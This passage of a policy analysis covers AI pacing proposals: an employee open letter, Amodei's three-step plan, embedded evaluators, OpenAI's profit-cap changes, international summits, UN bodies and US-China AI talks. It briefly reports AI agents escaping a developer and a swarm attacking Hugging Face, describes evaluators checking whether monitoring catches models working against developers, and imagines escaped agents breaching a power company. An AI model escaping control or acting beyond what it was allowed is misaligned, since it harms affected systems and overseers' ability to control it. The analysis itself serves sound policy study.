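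Another bias, which is harder to correct, is that companies announce the pauses they make, but outsiders don't hear about those that staff proposed and managers rejected. Five cases at two companies are also too few to establish how often competition outweighs safety concerns. In each case, the public record shows that other developers kept releasing models, and none is known to have slowed down because a rival did.

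### A letter that asks for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed what its agents had done, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

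The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Signing therefore put no company at a competitive disadvantage, so the signatures are weak evidence of what each company would give up, but stronger evidence that senior staff at rival companies think the present pace could become dangerous.

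In September, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could take over much of the internet.

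He also addressed the usual objection to a pause, that nobody knows what to do with the time. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment taught researchers little, but that current models do show alignment failures. He believes an extra year or two of work on these failures, before AI becomes critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

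His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first of the three steps, which puts it at the least competitive disadvantage because evaluators needn't slow anything down. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but the plan can preserve everyone's position only if everyone joins. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep the export controls on China and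 strengthen protection against the theft and copying of models.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and he promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's version would protect the public from misuse but would not address the escape of an unreleased model, as happened in July.

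Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and two weeks later he signed the White House Accord.

### What the companies have carried out since

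By the end of November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are much narrower than the original promise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. The team will look for signs that training rewarded models for working against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it.

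OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it doesn't amount to the employee-like access Altman promised. He thinks Anthropic's arrangement also falls short of the original idea. Both companies have intellectual property to protect, which gives them a reason to limit access even if they have no misconduct to hide.

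Nobody has agreed on a common limit. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei didn't say anyone would check or publish a log of how staff use the new model during the two weeks. An embedded evaluator could do that fairly easily.

At first, Anthropic's lobbying also fitted poorly with its essays. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws,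 and in November Amodei argued that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. The company may have changed its mind or started with what it thought could pass. Either way, public pressure seems to have moved the company towards stricter rules.

So far, rivals have matched the measure that takes little time but not those that take a lot. Altman copied the evaluator pledge within a day, but no other developer has announced a waiting period like Anthropic's. This supports Amodei's "Race to the Top" for practices that don't slow development, and suggests that competition alone won't spread the ones that do.

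### Promises to share the profits

OpenAI's former cap on investor returns was the closest any frontier developer has come to a windfall clause. In 2019, OpenAI created a company controlled by its nonprofit and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

*The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to let its profit caps rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years. In May 2025 Altman announced that the company would drop the caps altogether. He said they had made sense when one dominant AI project seemed likely, but not with many strong companies competing. Investors were also pressing OpenAI to restructure. A SoftBank-led investment of up to $40 billion could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company hadn't done so by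 the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also has the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

To see who gains from the new arrangement, suppose the old caps for all investors and staff totaled $1 trillion, ignoring the right to extra shares.

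| Total paid out to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. It also has wealth it can use now, instead of a claim that might have proved worthless. But the change removed most of the sharing in the scenario windfall clauses are designed for, where a single company captures a large part of the world's income. In the race example from Bova and colleagues' model, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.51 if every competitor gave away 26 percent of the prize. Under the earlier caps, a $10 trillion winner would have given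 away 90 percent, well above the share that produced full safety in the model.

The OpenAI Foundation first committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is a very large charitable budget, but it is less than 1 percent of what the foundation's OpenAI stake was worth in October 2025. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent a year, though the rule may not apply to this one. The commitment reserves no money for low-income countries, although they could benefit from a cheap cure as much as anyone. The foundation's wealth also rises with OpenAI's share price, so it would lose money if it used its control of the board to slow the company down.

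Anthropic's co-founders have personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they owned a tenth of the company between them (again an invented figure), the pledge would cover 8 percent of its value. They would choose the causes themselves, and the other shareholders would owe nothing. No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause that binds the company. Anthropic's listing has probably made one harder to adopt, because public shareholders would now have to accept a limit that wasn't there when they bought.

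## International negotiations on AI safety and access

The last step of Amodei's plan relies on governments because no company can bind its foreign rivals. Since 2023, governments have negotiated over AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China. Most of what they have agreed to so far, such as reports, annual meetings and a channel for warnings, puts them at little competitive disadvantage.

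### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories asked developers to test their models and be open about the results, but the declaration was not binding.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

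At the Paris summit in February 2025, France shifted the focus of international AI talks away from safety. The summit statement lists access for poorer countries, innovation, jobs and energy use among its priorities. It commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but doesn't mention catastrophe. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

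At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. It includes a voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources. The declaration discusses safety mainly in terms of secure and trustworthy systems, with industry leading through voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

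| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Named as a possibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Access for poorer countries | Welcomes help with building capacity | Among the first priorities | The central theme |
| Growth | Favours rules that support innovation | Innovation, with less concentrated markets | A main theme |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 | 88, including some organisations |
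| Frontier states that refused | None | United States | None |

### Did development push safety out?

One agreement can address both safety and access, although the table seems to show that access and growth displaced safety, since mentions of catastrophe disappeared as those two goals became more prominent. The Bletchley declaration, which addressed catastrophic risk, also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. Seoul is stronger evidence that the goals are compatible, because companies made stricter safety promises than before even though the organisers had added innovation and inclusion to the summit's official aims.

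Between Seoul and Paris, the United States also gained a new president who opposed AI regulation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that made other countries think they could compete. The host of each summit also writes the first draft of the declaration, and France and India both wanted investment. Three declarations are too few to separate the effects of these causes.

Safety and access did compete for the limited attention at a summit, though. The companies' promises are the clearest example. In Seoul they promised to stop if a model was too dangerous. In New Delhi leading developers promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili help people who speak those languages, but they don't replace a promise to stop.

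The number of signatures tripled between the Bletchley and Paris summits, but the increase reflects the longer guest list at least as much as the broader agenda. Britain invited only a small group of countries to Bletchley, and every country that came signed. About 100 countries sent representatives to Paris, and about 40 of them didn't sign. The broader agenda did give poorer countries a reason to attend and a text that mentioned their interests.

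A focus on access was not enough to win over the United States, which refused one such text in Paris but accepted another in New Delhi. The New Delhi text was compatible with the US rejection of global governance. Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because the text did not adequately address national security, which is hard to reconcile with its signing a text in New Delhi that covered the subject no more thoroughly.

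Most of the money announced at the summits went to the hosts' own industries. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, mainly from private sources. Current AI, a new partnership for public-interest AI, started with $400 million, less than 0.5% of that amount.

Some of the safety work continued elsewhere. The Bletchley summit's most durable result is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help write. The second edition, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, warns governments in detail about loss of control and biological misuse but doesn't recommend policies.

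### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It must produce at least one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss that report, among other matters. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

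These mandates limit what either body can produce. The panel can report that a danger is growing, but it cannot recommend that states license developers. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs that no government has to accept. Both bodies must also exclude military matters, the area in which two frontier states might most easily alarm each other.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. About 70 countries didn't vote.

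Low- and middle-income countries have mainly wanted a seat in the UN process, balanced regional membership of the panel, and help with computing power, data and training. They got the first two. The seat is a real gain for countries that were in none of the seven initiatives that Dennis and colleagues counted. But countries can't exchange their participation for chips, and NYU CIC's proposal for a framework with negotiable annexes goes well beyond anything the Assembly has authorised.

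The resolution provided no money for chips or training either. In New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, that would be about $22 million each. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, a country could rent about 1,300 H100 chips for a year, with nothing left for engineers. That would be enough computing power for useful local models, but only about a sixth of what a training run at the 10^26 threshold requires. At the same summit, the Indian government counted more than $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure in India.

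### What China offers

China has made access the main theme of its AI diplomacy. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, without a vote. That September, China promised training courses and joint research in an action plan. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

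China's offer suits recipients who distrust American conditions, and it also benefits China. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese systems are likely to buy more of them, and a Shanghai headquarters would give China influence over common standards. Training courses also cost less than chips, and China has no chips to spare. The American export programme has the same mixture of motives, with less emphasis on development.

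Chinese officials have also asked for global rules. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an opinion piece by an international relations scholar, notes that President Xi called for strong oversight at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 23 September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework". The request carried little risk and doesn't show what China would give up, because consensus would give China a veto and the United States had already rejected the idea.

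Senior Chinese advisers have opposed slowing AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong shortly after Amodei and Altman renewed their calls for caution at the end of November 2026. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, would regulate AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. They thus accept something close to an alignment requirement, and they favour working with the United States on safety. That leaves some room for a deal, though advisers don't negotiate for the government.

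### The American refusal

In his speech to the United Nations that September, President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that "we have to watch it". He objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but not necessarily to agreements between governments.

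Competition with China is the usual justification for not slowing American AI development, but an opinion piece in Business Standard disputes it. Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, so they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does.

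If Sheehan is right, the United States could slow down alone and lose less of its lead than the racing models imply. The gap would probably still shrink at first, just as a water-skier keeps moving for a while when the boat slows. A Chinese company that caught up would also have more reason to pay for original research. The comparison works best when the lead is large and rivals can copy only what is on sale, so it supports a modest slowdown better than a long one.

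US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the official who negotiates with China about AI safety. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

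*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The United States and China each published their own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two are nearly identical, but the American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text says "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

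| Date in 2026 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Regular dialogue and incident channel | In writing, in two separate texts |
| 10 November | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent said he expected it |
| 19 November | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account of the leaders' talk |
| 27 November | Next round of the dialogue | No published result |

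The incident channel is the most useful item. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning that it was an accident, with technical details to help the company stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. The channel has little effect on competitiveness because neither country has to slow down or reveal how its models work.

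A hotline for AI incidents helps only if somebody uses it. A developer may not know at first that its own agents caused an incident, and it may hesitate to tell its government. The government may then hesitate to admit a failure to a rival. China has left military lines unanswered in a crisis before, for example when its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

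Exchanging test methods would go further. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Bessent as hoping to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If both countries tested for the same dangers, neither could object that the other's tests were easier. But sharing a good test for a dangerous ability risks giving developers a way to measure their progress towards it. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. This would move the dialogue from warnings about accidents to duties to prevent them.

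The military understanding is much vaguer. Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed no major operation should start without a human involved. VOA did not find this in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account says only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It isn't clear whether an officer could approve a whole campaign once or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

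Even so, the idea addresses a real conflict between safety and military rivalry. An army that waits for a human decision is slower than one that doesn't, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can act faster than their adversaries. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those decisions are rare enough that a human check causes little delay. Extending the rule to drones and missile defence would cause more delay, which makes an unwritten promise less reassuring.

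The follow-up round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It would have met the September deadline, but there seems to be no public account of what it produced.

Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could suffer when those go badly. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The November chip rule was an early test. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met three days after Washington issued the rule. The Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The two governments can apparently discuss accidents while they fight over chips. But that may be only because they keep chips out of the discussion.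 If so, a speed limit, which depends on chips, would be much harder to negotiate.

### What a two-power deal would leave to everyone else

A safety agreement between the two frontier states would protect everyone, including countries that had no part in it. If it prevented the creation of an AI-designed pathogen, for example, Kenya would benefit as much as France. Two states can also negotiate faster than 190 can.

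Other countries would still be affected by choices they didn't make. The September texts mention the "benefits" of AI only as a topic for exchanging views, and contain no promise to share them. The two powers would decide which risks count as serious. They might agree quickly on pathogens, which threaten them both, and ignore fake news in a small country's election.

Losing access to open-weight models would be harder for poor countries. People there can use China's free models because China is competing with the United States. If the two governments agreed to keep dangerous weights from spreading, China would have to stop releasing some of these models. That could be right for a model that helps people make weapons. But both governments would also have commercial reasons to set a low threshold for which models count as dangerous, since a ban on free models would let their companies charge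 for access. Other countries would then bear more of the burden of the agreement than either signatory.

As a remedy, the deal could require the two powers to publish the test results that justify holding back a model, and to offer poorer countries a monitored version at a low price. Neither power has proposed this. They could also easily admit more countries to the incident channel, which would be useful because an escaped swarm might well attack servers in Brazil or Nigeria first.

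Some countries are already seeking a place in the talks. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands support international rules on military AI and a UN role in making them. John Gong, an economist in Beijing, says in the article that European states don't want to be left out of governance discussions even though they lack the capital and energy to lead in development. The Netherlands has leverage that most countries lack, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

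### Three models, each with something missing

A country outside the main blocs also has to decide whose systems to buy and whose rules to copy. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that every available choice has drawbacks. He thinks AI regulation serves human rights only when a regulator meets three conditions at once, and no major regulator meets more than two. The regulator must be able to enforce rules on the main developers in practice, have a strong technology industry within its reach, and be committed to rights regardless of what suits the state or the market.

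| Model | What is strong | What is missing | What a country that follows it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | The leading developers and cloud companies | Effective governance | Weak protection of privacy and equality |
| European | Commitment to rights | Control over the technology | Good rules for systems that others build |
| Chinese | Enforcement and a strong industry | Commitment to rights | Systems designed for surveillance |

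Risse cites a 2019 Carnegie Endowment count that found Chinese AI surveillance technology in at least 75 countries. The equipment was designed to show the state as much as possible and had few built-in protections. His judgment of the United States is harsher than the label "trilemma" suggests. He also sees serious deficits in its commitment to rights, so by his criteria it may meet only one of the three conditions.

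Risse admits that this isn't a strict trilemma, since the difficulty comes from existing regimes. One regulator could in principle meet all three conditions, and he can imagine reforms that would allow each bloc to meet them.

Countries can also combine approaches more freely than he implies. Kenya could pass a European-style privacy law, rent American chips, and run a Chinese open-weight model that its own engineers have checked, which would avoid some of the drawbacks in the table. But this combination would require skilled regulators, and each supplier may object to the others' equipment. Members of Pax Silica, for instance, get help with buying American AI partly so that they don't buy Chinese AI. Enforcement would remain the weak point, because Kenya still couldn't compel a foreign developer to change a model.

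His criteria cover rights but not catastrophic risk. A country worried mainly about a global disaster would care less about which regulatory model it copied at home than about whether the two frontier states restrained their AI developers.

### Shared computing through the G20

A group of countries could reduce the downsides of that choice by sharing computing power that no single supplier controls. On 24 September 2026, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which had earlier published the framework by Adan and colleagues, released *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*. The G20 is a plausible forum for such a scheme because it includes the two frontier states, the EU, the African Union and large middle-income countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, and is small enough to negotiate.

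A hypothetical pool could give 133 developing countries the use of 750 H100 chips each, about 100,000 in total, contributed by its members. At $2 per chip per hour, the pool would cost about $1.75 billion a year, so the $3 billion that Guterres wants would pay for about 20 months. Like the 750-chip limit in the November export rule, this allocation would allow local models but not a frontier training run.

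If all 133 combined their shares, however, they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month. The operator would have to prevent this or allow it only under an agreed safety regime, as with the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose. The operator would also need to know roughly what users were doing, and members would argue over who runs the pool. An American or Chinese operator would recreate the dependence that the pool is supposed to reduce. Rotating control, or using several data centres in different regions under one set of rules, would spread the operator's power but reduce efficiency somewhat.

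The timing is poor because the United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, the only African state that is a member in its own right. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could block a pool that looked like global control or gave Chinese companies a way around chip restrictions. It might accept one built largely on American equipment, since that would win customers for American suppliers. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the leaders' summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times.
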